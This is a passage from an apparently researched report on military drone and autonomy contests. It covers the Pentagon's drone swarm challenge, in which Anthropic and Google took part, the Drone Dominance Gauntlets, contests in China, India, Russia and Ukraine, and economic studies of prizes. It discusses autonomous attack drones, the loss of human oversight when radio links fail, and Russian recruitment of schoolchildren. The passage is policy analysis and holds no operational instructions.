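Anthropic applied while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its Claude models. According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV reprinted as *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, Claude would have interpreted the commander's intent and coordinated the fleet, without choosing targets or making weapons decisions. Anthropic also proposed joint research with the Pentagon on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, the company thought the work complied with its ban on fully autonomous weapons because a human could still monitor the swarm and stop it. That argument is weakest when the radio link fails, and DIU told companies in its guidance to expect such failures.

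Bloomberg could not establish why the Pentagon turned Anthropic down. On 27 February, after the selection, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with the company. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic decided the bid.

Google won a place in the drone swarm contest but told the government on 11 February that it would not continue, citing a lack of "resourcing". *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a Bloomberg story reposted by UAS Vision, reports that internal records showed the decision followed an ethics review. Several employees who had worked on the bid were disappointed. A spokesperson said Google had "decided not to pursue a bid", although it had already submitted one, so that it could concentrate on work where its models were most effective. The spokesperson did not answer questions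 about the review.

In April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", a day after more than 580 employees had urged it to refuse such work. Google had withdrawn from the drone contest more than two months earlier, though The Next Web's headline puts both events on the same day. Google told Bloomberg that giving the Pentagon access to its models stopped short of developing special ones for it. According to the deal's text, the models should not be used for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The Next Web objects that Google cannot see what happens on a classified network, so it would have difficulty knowing whether the Pentagon complied. Leaving the contest kept Google's engineers from building swarm software, but the Pentagon may still be able to use Google's models in that software.

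### No winner by early December

The original six-month schedule would have ended around August. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said on 19 November it had advanced the programme, but did not name a winner. The Pentagon promised to publish the results when the challenge was complete and gave no date for that.

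The work now seems to come under Project Agincourt, a Pentagon office for unmanned systems. Its chief executive, Owen West, was also running DIU when it announced the latest Gauntlet results. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the office has been preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in the autumn. Such a command would be an obvious user of the winning software. The Pentagon has not yet announced an order, although it promised in January that successful companies would go straight into follow-on contracts.

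### The Drone Dominance Gauntlets

The Drone Dominance contests, called Gauntlets, have led to purchases much sooner. The Pentagon started the program in December 2025 with about $1 billion to spend on one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target, and planned four main rounds. Military operators fly the companies' drones, and each company's score determines its place on a public leaderboard and the size of its order. A company that finishes third can still get an order for thousands of drones, whereas a team that just misses the prize in an ordinary competition gets nothing.

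The first Gauntlet took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026, and led to orders for about 30,000 drones. By mid-June the Pentagon had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more to the armed services (ExecutiveGov, 2026). These drones were a small part of the order, but they came only about three months after the contest.

For the second round, 49 companies came to Camp Grayling, Michigan, in June for a 12-day qualifier. Terrill (2026), in *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon’s drone industry*, reports that officials judged the drones' performance, how easy they were to use and whether each company could produce them in quantity. Nineteen companies went through to the Gauntlet itself, at Fort Carson, Colorado, where operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 entries, or about 81 sorties for each. There were two categories:

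- Deep strike tested attacks at long distance. Perennial Autonomy came first, followed by Hyperscale, Neros, Skycutter and Swarm Defense Technologies.
- Close-quarters battle tested drones in confined spaces. Neros came first, followed by ORQA US, XTEND Reality, Vector and ModalAI.

The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from these nine companies, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). Neros, the company founded by drone racers, received an order for 14,000 and Perennial received one for 8,000, together more than a third of the total. Neros would need about seven months to fill its order at its late-2025 production rate.

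DIU stressed how much the drones had improved. In the first Gauntlet only 24% flew 10 kilometres, while in the second all 11 entries tested at long distance reached 15. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because those 11 were entered specifically for deep strike and had passed a qualifier that eliminated 30 companies. An attack drone also needs more than range, as the losses to jamming in Jajcay's records show.

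A round for drones that drop bombs was due to begin in October. The third main Gauntlet should follow in spring 2027 and the last one that autumn.

### The ban on Chinese parts

The competition bans drones with Chinese-made components or materials. Most of the companies competing for about $300 million in contracts failed to meet that condition, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family Win*. If "most" refers to the 19 companies in the second Gauntlet, at least ten failed. Ten companies also missed both leaderboards, but the matching number may be a coincidence, since a company could also miss them by flying badly.

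The rule exists because China makes most of the world's small-drone hardware and could stop selling it to the United States in a crisis. A ban on materials is stricter than a ban on parts, because an American company could assemble its own motors and still fail if the magnets inside them came from China. DIU described the winning drones as coming from "a supply chain more closely tied to the American industrial base" than those in the first Gauntlet. That description indicates progress, but it doesn't establish that every part complies.

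The ban makes it harder to enter, as Neros found when it had to replace its Chinese suppliers. Two teenagers starting today could still build a fast drone from Chinese parts, but they could not enter it in a Gauntlet. The ban also probably makes the drones more expensive. At $300 million for 60,000 drones, the average price is $5,000, ten times what Jajcay's team in Ukraine spent on materials for a sortie. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a purchase price includes wages, factories and profit.

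### How much the attack drones do by themselves

People flew the drones in the Gauntlets, and the contest mainly tests aircraft and manufacturing, not autonomy. But several of the drones can take over part of the pilot's job. Neros's winning drone, the Archer AI, has what the company calls terminal guidance. Terrill, citing the company's description, reports that the operator picks a target and the drone then flies itself there. This helps most at the end of an attack, when jamming or low ground is likely to break the radio link.

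So a person still chooses the target, while software handles the last part of the flight. This is narrower autonomy than the Orchestrator's final phase seems to call for, but it does remove one safeguard. If the link breaks after the operator picks the target, nobody can call the drone back when a civilian walks into view.

Perennial says in a press release that its drones delivered "precise, autonomous engagement" under contested conditions. This could mean the same last-stage guidance or something more independent. The leaderboard ranks whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of Perennial's success came from its software.

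### The winners' investors

Perennial, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, won the deep-strike category by a wide margin, according to *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO won* (Amir, 2026). The Information reports that President Trump's family backed one or more of the winning start-ups. That creates a conflict of interest, because the president's administration sets the tests and places the orders.

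The Gauntlets' design offers some protection against favoritism. Soldiers fly every drone under the same conditions, and rivals can see the leaderboard and complain, which is better than a purchasing office deciding in private. But officials still decide what to test, how much each test counts and how many drones to order at each rank. Investors' names do not show that anyone adjusted a score, but to rule that out, outsiders would need individual test results and the formula that links scores to orders.

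Perennial hardly depended on the contest. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon gave it a $500 million contract for counter-drone technology, after the company developed an interceptor for Ukraine. Its 8,000 attack drones would bring in about $40 million at the average price of $5,000.

### Compared with a classic prize

| | Desert race, 2005 | Orchestrator | Second Gauntlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 195 teams | undisclosed | 49 companies |
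| Reward | $2 million | up to $100 million, with contracts promised | orders for about 60,000 drones |
| What the sponsor published | a technical paper from every team | the task, but not the entrants | rankings and some test results |
| Purchases so far | none directly | none announced | yes |

The Gauntlets solve the main weakness of DARPA's early contests, which ended without a buyer, but they are open to a narrower field. In 2005, a university team could win with a modified production car and release its methods to everyone. A Gauntlet entrant needs a supply chain free of Chinese parts and a credible plan for mass production. It also has a strong reason to keep its design secret, because it will face the same companies again in six months.

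The Pentagon has still found many newcomers. Of the 19 companies at Fort Carson, 15 were founded within the past 13 years, and eight of those within the past four. Ascent AeroSystems, for example, began in 2014 with a drone meant to fit in a hiker's backpack. These firms are outsiders compared with Lockheed Martin, though more established than the students and hobbyists of 2005. About half had a drone on the Pentagon's lists of approved models before they qualified. J.R. Mullis, a former air force contracting officer who now advises defence start-ups, told Terrill that the finalists were more mature than the average drone start-up and "able to be deployed right now". That suits a buyer in a hurry, but it also means the contest mostly chose among existing companies. The prospect of an order may still have persuaded some of them to build better drones.

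### An established firm wins an open call

The navy's Tactical Missile Innovation Prize Challenge shows how a contest open to many can still favour a large company. It opened in January 2026 and attracted more than 40 businesses, universities and research organisations, according to the Naval Postgraduate School, which ran it with the Office of Naval Research. Five finalists presented to a panel, and Anduril won $200,000.

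The navy wanted a method of developing missiles more cheaply and adapting them more easily, along with a plan for carrying it out, rather than a missile itself. Judges assessed the strength, credibility and feasibility of each approach. The contest was closer to a grant than to a prize, since the money rewarded a promising proposal. A company with thousands of employees and weapons already in production can also show credibility more easily. The idea for the contest came from the doctoral research of Dillon Pierce, a Marine major who assembled experimental rockets in a school laboratory and launched them in the Mojave Desert.

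The cash is trivial for Anduril, and the continuing work with the navy is probably worth more. Other entrants with viable proposals may get research agreements with the school, but these do not guarantee orders.

While some contests have become more closed in 2026, a $100 million DIU challenge for unmanned boats that launch drones is open to foreign companies. Entrants can offer just a vessel, a drone or a payload and let DIU match them with partners. GovConWire reports that DIU has set aside another $200 million for agreements with successful companies, though no one has won yet.

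In May the army and DIU also offered $30 million for driverless cars to use on military bases. They are seeking "consumer-proven" technology, and the announcement (DIU, 2026) cites the driverless taxis that civilians can already order in Phoenix and Atlanta. The Pentagon is now using a contest to buy from an industry that engineers from DARPA's races helped create.

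## Contests in China, India, Russia and Ukraine

Armed forces outside the United States also use contests to find technology and people. China's army has tested unmanned ground vehicles against each other since 2014, and India's air force opened a contest for drone swarms in 2018. In Russia, arms companies set problems for school pupils. Ukraine funds weapons developers through open calls, and some of what they build reaches soldiers within months.

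| | China: ground vehicle contest | India: Mehar Baba | Russia: Berloga and Big Challenges | Ukraine: Brave1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 2014 | 2018 | 2022 (Berloga) | 2023 |
| Entrants | universities, state and private firms, military colleges | Indian start-ups and university teams | school pupils | mainly Ukrainian developers |
| Size | 136 teams in 2018 | 154 applicants | over 600,000 players of the game | over 3,600 registered developments |
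| Known military result | no order publicly traced to it | 200 attack drones ordered | some pupils did design work for the military | some systems used in combat |

### China's ground vehicles and drone swarms

The Chinese army calls its unmanned ground vehicle contest Kuayue Xianzu, which English-language reports translate as "Overcoming Obstacles", "Conquer Obstacle" or "Crossing Obstacles". The military's Equipment Department sponsored the 2016 contest, and 73 teams from 44 universities and companies entered the preliminary round, according to Shephard Media's *China explores military UGV designs*. The 22 finalists performed battlefield tasks, searched an urban area and carried loads through mountains. Army Recognition's *Chinese army to organize unmanned ground system challenge Conquer Obstacle 2016* reports that five teams won, one in each class of vehicle. The winners included the army's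 Military Transportation University and the company Sunward Equipment.

Two years later the number of teams had almost doubled, to 136. Asymmetric Dialogue's *China holds UGV competition with focus on autonomy, mobility* (2018) cites the Chinese defence ministry's count of the 61 organisations that led them: 26 private companies, 14 military colleges, 11 research institutes and 10 state-owned companies. DARPA had barred American military academies from its first desert race, but the Chinese army let its colleges compete, so some of the people who developed skills through the contest were already in the armed forces.

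CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found the army's notice for the fifth contest, held in 2023. The contest had separate parts for complete systems, concepts and algorithms. A team without a vehicle could presumably enter the last two.

CSET also examined 14 contests that the Chinese military announced in 2023 and 2024, and 18 reported in Chinese news. More than half of the second group involved drones or defences against them. One of the military's own contests, "Game of Huashan-2023", set small drone swarms against each other. The swarms had to strike targets precisely, intercept an opponent on its route and surround it. The contest also included a head-to-head duel as a demonstration. The software received the targets' live positions and had to coordinate the drones' attacks while the opponent reacted. As in the AlphaDogfight Trials, the software did not have to find the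 enemy, so the contest tested tactics more than sensing.

The notice for another swarm contest described China's defences against drone swarms as low in autonomy, poor at handling several targets at once and slow to respond. Any military that issues an open call risks revealing its weaknesses to rivals, because it has to describe a problem publicly before outsiders can solve it. Chinese organisers do withhold some details. One notice gives the contest's name as "XXXX-2024", and another identifies the host only as "a certain Army unit".

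Organisers are making the route from contest to purchase more explicit. For a 2025 contest in which aircraft, boats and underwater craft work together, they promised to develop the best technologies under the next five-year plan and to give the best equipment priority in fast-track purchasing. Winners of a contest for very cheap drones may enter procurement lists, an arrangement close to the Pentagon's Gauntlets. But CSET records only the organisers' promises, not the army's purchases, and no public source seems to link a fielded Chinese system or an engineer's later career to one of these contests.

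### India's Mehar Baba contest

The Indian Air Force opened the Mehar Baba Swarm Drone Competition in October 2018 to Indian entrants only. ThePrint's *3 Indian start-ups win IAF swarm drone competition* reports that the air force cut 154 applicants to 54, then to 20. Each of the 20 had to fly ten drones over 10 kilometres and make ten drops of medical supplies. The air force reimbursed them 2.5 million rupees each, roughly $34,000 at the time. The five that remained had to cover 50 kilometres with 20 drones while coping with jamming, hostile drones and the loss of satellite positioning.

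In *IAF Mehar Baba Prize Competition*, Aniket Gupta describes leading a student team of 65 researchers at Delhi Technological University that built a swarm of 25 aircraft and reached the final five. He says the contest's purpose was humanitarian aid and disaster relief.

The air force planned wider uses for the drones. When the air force announced the results after three years, ThePrint reported that at least two companies could expect contracts for surveillance, attack and electronic warfare drones, and that the state's defence research organisation would give winners weapons to fit to them. A swarm that can find a place 50 kilometres away under jamming and drop a medical kit there can also drop a bomb, so the change of purpose required little new technology.

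ThePrint named three winners: NewSpace, Dhaksha Unmanned Systems and the Delhi students with an industrial partner. Mobility Outlook's *Indian Air Force Nearing Acquisition Of Indigenous Swarm Drone Technology* reports that a fourth, Veda, won the award for innovation. In August 2023 the air force gave Veda the largest order known to have come through the contest, for 200 jet-powered loitering munitions. These drones circle until they find a target and then crash into it. Quwa's *Indian Air Force’s Sureshastra Mk1 Loitering Munition* puts the contract at 3 billion rupees, or $31 million, about $155,000 per drone.

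Some orders credited to the Mehar Baba contest came through other channels. NewSpace, run by the former air force officer Sameer Joshi, won a $15 million army order for 100 swarm drones in September 2021, shortly before the contest's awards. The company told Janes that the army had used emergency purchasing powers it gained during tensions with China. The army had also run its own trials, in which NewSpace beat other bidders, according to Swarajya's *Army awards 15 million contract for 100 swarm drones*. A later order for solar-powered surveillance drones came through a different defence ministry programme, ThePrint reported. Preparing for Mehar Baba may still have improved NewSpace's drones.

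The rules required entrants to develop proprietary designs, which gave them little reason to publish. The contest's technology and most of its benefits stayed with Indian companies, several of which now supply the armed forces.

The second contest, launched in April 2022, was for drones that find debris on runways. ThePrint's *Ayaan Autonomous Systems Wins Prestigious Mehar Baba Competition-II of Indian Air Force*, a press release from the winning company, announced the result in February 2025. According to the release, which was carried by ANI, the government had set aside another 3 billion rupees to buy the drones, which makes an order more likely but does not guarantee one.

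### Russia's school contests

In Russia the contests start with a computer game. State-backed organisers launched Berloga, or "Bear's Den", in occupied Sevastopol in July 2022, a few months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Players play as intelligent bears who use drones to defend their honey from swarms of bees. In another Berloga game, they fly a quadcopter to exact coordinates to deliver cargo. Doing well can add 10 points to a pupil's school-leaving exam score.

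The Insider's *We must not say it's for the war*, an investigation by an exiled Russian news outlet, describes the game as the first stage of a recruitment pipeline. Good players can go on to Big Challenges, a contest for pupils in years 7 to 11, roughly ages 13 to 17. It drew a record 16,500 applications in 2025. More than 430 finalists work on unsolved problems brought by companies. In 2024 one team improved drone navigation for the aircraft maker Yakovlev, and another built a drone-detection system for Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. Yelena Shmeleva, who heads the centre that runs the contest, has said it helps partners find talented staff "while they're still in school".

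An Insider journalist interviewed three finalists, whose names the outlet changed:

- Vladislav, 18, had designed a fixed-wing drone on which a private company tested electronic warfare equipment. He had begun working with companies at 16 or 17.
- Maksim, 17, said pupils made mounts and release mechanisms for the front without pay. He also said organisers had forbidden his team to say its project was for the war, so it invented civilian uses.
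- Stas, 15, was designing an attack drone to cost 150,000 roubles instead of 800,000. He said he had trained soldiers to fly when he was 13.

The journalist had posed as a reporter for state media in the hope that people would speak more freely, according to The Guardian's *Russia using children to design and test its military drones, investigation finds* (2025). People did, but teenagers may also have exaggerated to an outlet they thought was friendly, and they refused to name most of the companies. Mikhail Lutsky, who runs educational projects at the drone maker Geoscan, supported part of the teenagers' account. Believing he was talking to a contest employee, he said some entrants had been making a drone for the war, though he did not know whether the project went any further.

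This is good evidence that some pupils did military design work during or after the contests, but much weaker evidence that a contest entry became a weapon in service. Maksim said Yakovlev had used a team's prototype, but the company has not publicly confirmed this. The Insider documents in detail weapons work by a few teenagers. Hundreds of thousands of people play the game, but these findings fall far short of the claim in the article's subtitle that hundreds of thousands of schoolchildren are building drones that kill Ukrainians. The real number could still be large. The head of a drone centre at Samara University told a forum that many if not all of its young people, some as young as 15, were helping the front.

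Neither The Insider nor The Guardian reports a formal reply from the Russian government, but officials defended the practice to undercover callers. Aleksey Fedoseev, the head of Berloga, called training teenagers to support the front "normal practice" when he thought he was speaking to a colleague from the state agency behind the project. Dmitry Afanasyev, a deputy minister of education and science, said that early involvement "creates a funnel" that later produces specialists.

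Drone racing for children is a second route. In June 2025 the Kremlin announced Pilots of the Future, a state-funded championship for children aged seven and over, and President Vladimir Putin told the sports ministry and the Drone Racing Federation to lower their minimum age from 10, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin announces drone-flying championship for children 7 and over* (2025). Defense Express' *russia Involves Children as Young as Seven in Drone Training in Sevastopol* reported that about 50 children aged 7 to 18 had reached a regional contest in Sevastopol by October 2026.

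The Drone Racing Federation, which co-runs the championship, presents itself as a sports body. *Russia’s nationwide drone racing program presents itself as a sport for kids* (Meduza, 2026) found that the federation rents its premises from Rustekhdron, a maker of attack drones, and that its president reportedly owned 29.5% of the company in early 2024. In 2024 the federation and Gaskar, which makes a military reconnaissance drone, held a design contest for teenagers, and a Gaskar representative promised jobs with "decent pay" to the most talented. *Russia’s military drone industry is cultivating its next generation of recruits* (Antonova, 2026) reports that some of the federation's coaches say openly that their students go to war once they have learned to fly.

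These contests serve much more to recruit people than to develop capabilities. Their organisers also know far more about entrants than Anduril does about those in its race. Talant, a state portal that Fedoseev helped to create, has logged more than a million achievements by pupils, in video games as well as schoolwork, and contest juries can search it for candidates. Demand for operators is large, with Russian authorities reportedly planning to recruit about 44,000 students into drone forces, roughly 2% of the student population, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The rise of ‘drone studies’* (2026). It is unknown how many of them will have come through the contests.

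### Ukraine's open calls

Ukraine set up Brave1 in 2023 to bring together weapons developers, soldiers and government offices. Its rules, the Innovation Development Fund's *Положення про Грантову програму Brave1* (2024) ("Regulations on the Brave1 grant programme"), provide for a competition whose winners receive non-repayable funding. Most of these awards are, strictly speaking, grants rather than prizes. The Ukrainian Defence Ministry's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects* lists 53 priorities, with grants of 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias (very roughly $12,000 to $190,000), depending on how mature the technology is.

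By November 2025, 18 developers had applied to Brave1's call for missile proposals. All of them proposed ways to shoot down drones, and four also proposed ballistic missiles. A military commission reviewed the proposals and heard the teams' pitches, independent experts made a separate assessment, and Brave1's supervisory board made the decision. Eight companies received funding, according to Militarnyi's *Eight Companies Secure Brave1 Funding for Ballistic and Air Defense Missile Development*.

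The organisers capped the cost of the air-defence missiles at $20,000 to $25,000 per launch, because the jet-powered attack drones they target cost Russia $100,000 to $150,000 each. LB.ua's *Brave1 chief details new defences against Russian jet drones* (2026) reported in September that, according to Brave1's head, Andriy Hrytsenyuk, six companies had received more than a billion hryvnias for this work. The last contracts dated from January. Hrytsenyuk also said that one system Brave1 had funded was already bringing down Russian Banderol missile-drones. If that system came from the January contracts, it reached combat within eight months of the contract.

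Hackathons are smaller and faster contests that last a few days. At the defence ministry's first hackathon, which Brave1 helped organise, 12 teams won $10,000 each for work on target recognition, navigation and communications, according to Opanasenko's *The Ministry of Defense announced the winners of the first drone hackathon*. UNN's *12 winners of the hackathon received $10000 each* reports that the ministry then held weekly online meetings between developers and soldiers. At another hackathon, 50 teams presented ways to stop Shahed attack drones, and three Ukrainian manufacturers won $1 million each to carry out their plans, according to Mind.ua's *Three companies to receive $1 million each for developing Shahed destruction technology*.

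The programme as a whole has grown quickly. An early announcement, Odessa Journal's *Ukrainian developers have received over $1,000,000 in grants for defense technologies*, counted 57 funded developments. By June 2026, according to Euromaidan Press, Brave1 had:

- registered more than 3,600 developments
- paid out $50 million in grants
- obtained NATO stock codes for 300 products
- processed more than $235 million in procurement orders.

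The grant total is hard to reconcile with an earlier one. In December 2025 ArmyInform, a Ukrainian military news agency, put the grants at more than 2.6 billion hryvnias (about $60 million) and the number of developers involved at over 2,350. The two totals may cover different programmes. None of the figures measures how many funded systems troops regularly use. A stock code makes a product easier for the armed forces to buy and track, but it does not prove that any unit has it, and the orders may include products that never won a grant. ArmyInform's *Accounting Chamber* (2025) reports that state auditors found the grants had sped up development, but its source for the findings is Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister responsible for the programme.

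Individual cases are more convincing. A Brave1 participant has built a drone that intercepts Shaheds, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors* reports successful combat tests in the Kharkiv region. After the operator picks a target and gives the order, the drone flies to the target, recognises it and attacks. The ministry says 95% of the interception is automated. This task suits software better than most attacks do, because few civilian objects look or fly like a Shahed.

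Ukraine publishes programme totals and general priorities, but much less about designs, which an enemy would use within weeks. Its contests also do little recruiting in the usual sense, because developers mostly stay in their own companies and sell to the military. According to Odessa Journal, Brave1 planned to have front-line units, which are potential customers, help choose the winners on stage at its 2026 start-up contest.

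### Who copied whom

In the best-documented cases of copying, Ukraine's allies copied Ukraine. In September 2026 Martin Jõesaar, of the EU Defence Innovation Office in Kyiv, told Resilience Media that DefTech Forge, a fast EU funding programme for defence start-ups, draws on the Brave1 model. NATO (2026) had already announced a joint competition with Ukraine, worth €10 million in contracts, in which companies apply through Brave1's website. Ukraine helped set up that competition, so it was as much cooperation as copying.

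A similar transfer may be under way between Russia and China. The Insider reports talks about bringing Berloga into Chinese schools. Afanasyev said Russia could follow the example of Chinese training that gives farm drone operators a military qualification. The talks and the official's remark show interest in both directions, but not adoption.

The argument that China copied DARPA is based on the timing and format of its contests. China's National Natural Science Foundation launched a contest for driverless cars in 2009, two years after the Urban Challenge. According to Xi'an Jiaotong University (2023), the contest was meant to test Chinese research on perception and driving in real conditions. By the end of 2024, the Chinese air force had held a contest in which programs fought one-on-one air battles, much as in the AlphaDogfight Trials. It also covered medium-range combat and drew 306 teams,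 compared with eight in the Trials. CSET's survey of the Chinese contests does not mention DARPA. DARPA probably still had some influence, because its races were famous and its rules and the teams' papers were public.

India and DARPA both narrowed a large field in stages. India may have borrowed this format from DARPA or arrived at it independently, since any sponsor with many untested applicants has reason to use it.

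India's contest opened in 2018, more than three years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and China's ground vehicle contest is older still, so the war cannot explain why either began. It does explain much of what Russia and Ukraine have done since the invasion. Archipelago, a Russian training event run by Berloga's partners, covered start-ups and the digital economy in 2022 and mainly drones from 2023. China's contests against drone swarms also date from 2023 and may also be a response to the war, although the Chinese army had its own reasons to prepare for swarms.

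## How much of the progress and the hiring the contests caused

Contests that reached outsiders have mostly sent people to civilian employers, while the fastest deliveries to troops came from contests with a buyer waiting. The four questions give these answers:

| Contest | Who could enter | Published | People afterwards | Military result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA car races, 2004–07 | American-led teams | technical papers | best-known entrants to civilian firms | prototype supply trucks, due about 2028 |
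| Robotics Challenge, 2012–15 | foreign teams too | papers, free software tools | Google bought the strongest early team | no known order |
| Subterranean Challenge, 2018–21 | foreign teams too | long papers, data | several start-ups | some defence customers |
| AlphaPilot, 2018–19 | teams worldwide | winner's methods, flight logs | top two teams stayed at universities | no known order |
| AlphaDogfight, 2019–20 | eight teams DARPA chose | one team's training methods | mostly stayed in defence | software tested on real fighters |
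| Abu Dhabi league, from 2025 | international teams | code and data | too early to say | no known order |
| AI Grand Prix, 2026 | most nationalities, not Russians | very little | no hire announced | nothing directly |
| Lift Challenge, 2026 | mainly Americans | results | too early to say | no order yet |
| Orchestrator, 2026 | companies with nearly finished software | the task, not the entrants | in existing companies | no order announced |
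| Gauntlets, 2026 | companies avoiding Chinese parts | rankings, some results | in existing companies | about 90,000 drones ordered or planned |
| China's ground vehicle contest, from 2014 | Chinese firms, universities, military colleges | winners, entry numbers | some already in the army | no order publicly traced |
| Mehar Baba, India, from 2018 | Indian start-ups and students | little | several firms supply the military | 200 attack drones ordered |
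| Russian school contests, from 2022 | school pupils | little on military work | some did military design work | no entry confirmed in service |
| Brave1, Ukraine, from 2023 | mainly Ukrainian developers | totals, few designs | mostly in their own companies | some systems in combat |

### Who gained the people, and how long delivery took

Google gained engineers from the car races because it had money and a project ready when the races ended. Entrants in the AlphaDogfight Trials and the Gauntlets mostly stayed in defence, where most of them already worked or were looking for customers. The founders of Neros moved into arms work from a hobby rather than from a military contest.

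Delivery times vary widely. Soldiers received drones from the first Gauntlet about three months later. India's large order came almost five years after its contest opened. The army's driverless trucks should arrive about 22 years after Stanley won the desert race. The Pentagon had about $1 billion to spend on attack drones when the Gauntlets began, whereas the army had no funded programme to buy driverless trucks in 2005.

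The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found something similar in ordinary research. According to Defense One's *GAO* (2015), the agency studied ten DARPA projects and identified four things that helped a technology reach users: existing military or commercial demand, DARPA's sustained interest in the field, cooperation with the future user, and clear technical goals that the project met. GAO also reviewed another Pentagon programme, the Rapid Innovation Program, and found that a committed military user and mature technology could help.

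The Gauntlets were fast partly because companies arrived with drones they could soon mass-produce. The three months don't include the years of earlier development. A waiting buyer probably shortens the last stage of the process, but these cases aren't enough to estimate by how much.

### What might have happened anyway

No vehicle finished DARPA's first desert race, and five finished the second 19 months later. Not all of that improvement can be credited to the contest. Strong teams choose to enter, and some bring years of research that other sponsors paid for, as Carnegie Mellon did in 2007. Sensors and computers also get better and cheaper without contests. But the contests deserve credit for some of the progress in sensors, because Velodyne's spinning laser, one of the most important, came from an entrant in the 2005 race.

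People also remember the contests that worked. Stine lists several NASA contests from the same decade that are rarely cited now, for digging up simulated moon soil, extracting oxygen from it, transmitting power without wires and making stronger tethers. None of these had produced a winner by mid-2009. A study of only famous prizes would leave them out. CSET's *How Prize Competitions Enable AI Innovation*, which argues for more federal prizes, says "There are rarely failures" because a contest without a winner still sets a benchmark. By that standard, almost no result could count as evidence against prizes.

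A fair test needs a comparison group. The best studies that have one concern farm machinery, programming puzzles and air force research awards.

### Prizes for farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England began holding contests for new machinery in 1839. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards over the following century and compared the prizes on offer with British patents in the same fields.

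The society might have offered prizes in fields that were already advancing quickly, so the researchers looked closely at 1856 to 1872, when it rotated its prizes through three groups of machines on a schedule fixed in advance. A field's natural pace of invention is unlikely to have matched that schedule, which makes a rise in patents in prize years better evidence that the prizes caused it.

Over the whole century, each extra gold medal on offer in a field was associated with 53% more entrants. In the rotation years, an extra gold medal raised the number of patents by 12% to 16% and the number of valuable patents, those whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, by 23%. Doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1%.

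But the 53% and 23% estimates both became statistically uncertain once the researchers accounted for prize money, which the society often offered alongside medals. Outside the rotation years, they found no significant effect on patents.

Brunt and colleagues also checked whether prizes merely drew inventors away from other farm machinery, and found that inventors were not significantly more likely to switch fields when a prize was on offer. Patents also rose among people who never entered the contests, perhaps because they learned from the prizes which problems mattered. But some inventors may have delayed a patent until a prize year, or patented a machine only because they were about to show it in public, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were.

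*Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, however, found that people with commercially valuable inventions usually patented them and ignored the prizes. That society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a patent and a prize, while the agricultural society let them have both. DARPA's contests are closer to the agricultural ones, since entrants keep their inventions. Even so, SCHAFT, the best team in the Robotics Challenge trials, left the contest to work on a commercial product.

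The finding about medals probably carries over to autonomy contests. DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials attracted eight teams, including Lockheed Martin, without prize money. But a medal helped a Victorian manufacturer sell ploughs to thousands of farmers, whereas a military robot may have only one customer. Patents are a poor measure of progress in software because many developers publish their work or keep it secret instead of patenting it.

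### How many rivals to admit

Anduril opened its race to about 3,000 teams, while DARPA chose eight for its dogfights. Economists have often argued for small contests, because people try less hard when they have little chance of winning. However, a large field gives the sponsor more chances of finding an exceptional solution.

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested both ideas with records from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Competitors had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and nearly all competed in groups of 15 to 20. Group sizes varied largely by chance, partly because some people signed up but did not appear, so the researchers could compare groups of different sizes working on the same problem. They had 9,661 such comparisons across 645 problems.

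Each extra rival lowered the average score by about 5 points, from a mean of 283. The best score in a group hardly changed overall, but with each extra rival it fell by about 5 points on problems that drew on one field of knowledge and rose by about 2 on problems that combined several.

An autonomy stack draws on several fields, so this result supports admitting many teams. It only weakly supports admitting thousands, because the study has little data on contests with more than about 20 rivals. A programmer who loses a TopCoder contest also loses little more than an hour, while a robotics team may lose a year of work and a vehicle.

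*Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, examined 2,775 contestants whom TopCoder had assigned to contests at random. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. Large contests may therefore suit a company that wants to hire a few exceptional engineers better than a government that wants to train many competent ones.

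Companies already use TopCoder to find staff. Intel, Facebook, Google and Microsoft sponsored its contests and encouraged some job candidates to earn a rating there. Employers can see from the results who is good, but those people may have been just as good before they entered. Likewise, if Anduril hires an engineer through its race, the overall supply of engineers may not have grown.

### Air force awards and the firms that just missed them

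The evidence closest to military contests comes from the US Air Force's research awards for small businesses. The Air Force traditionally asked for something specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly lost. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the available money determined the cut-off. Firms just above and just below the cut-off should be similar, so later differences between them probably come from the award. The main sample had 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before. The study tracked them until early 2023.

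| Later outcome | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the programme | up 11.4 percentage points | no gain |
| Venture capital | up about 12 points | no gain |
| At least one patent | up 8.9 points | no gain |
| Further awards from the same programme | no effect | more likely, though uncertain |

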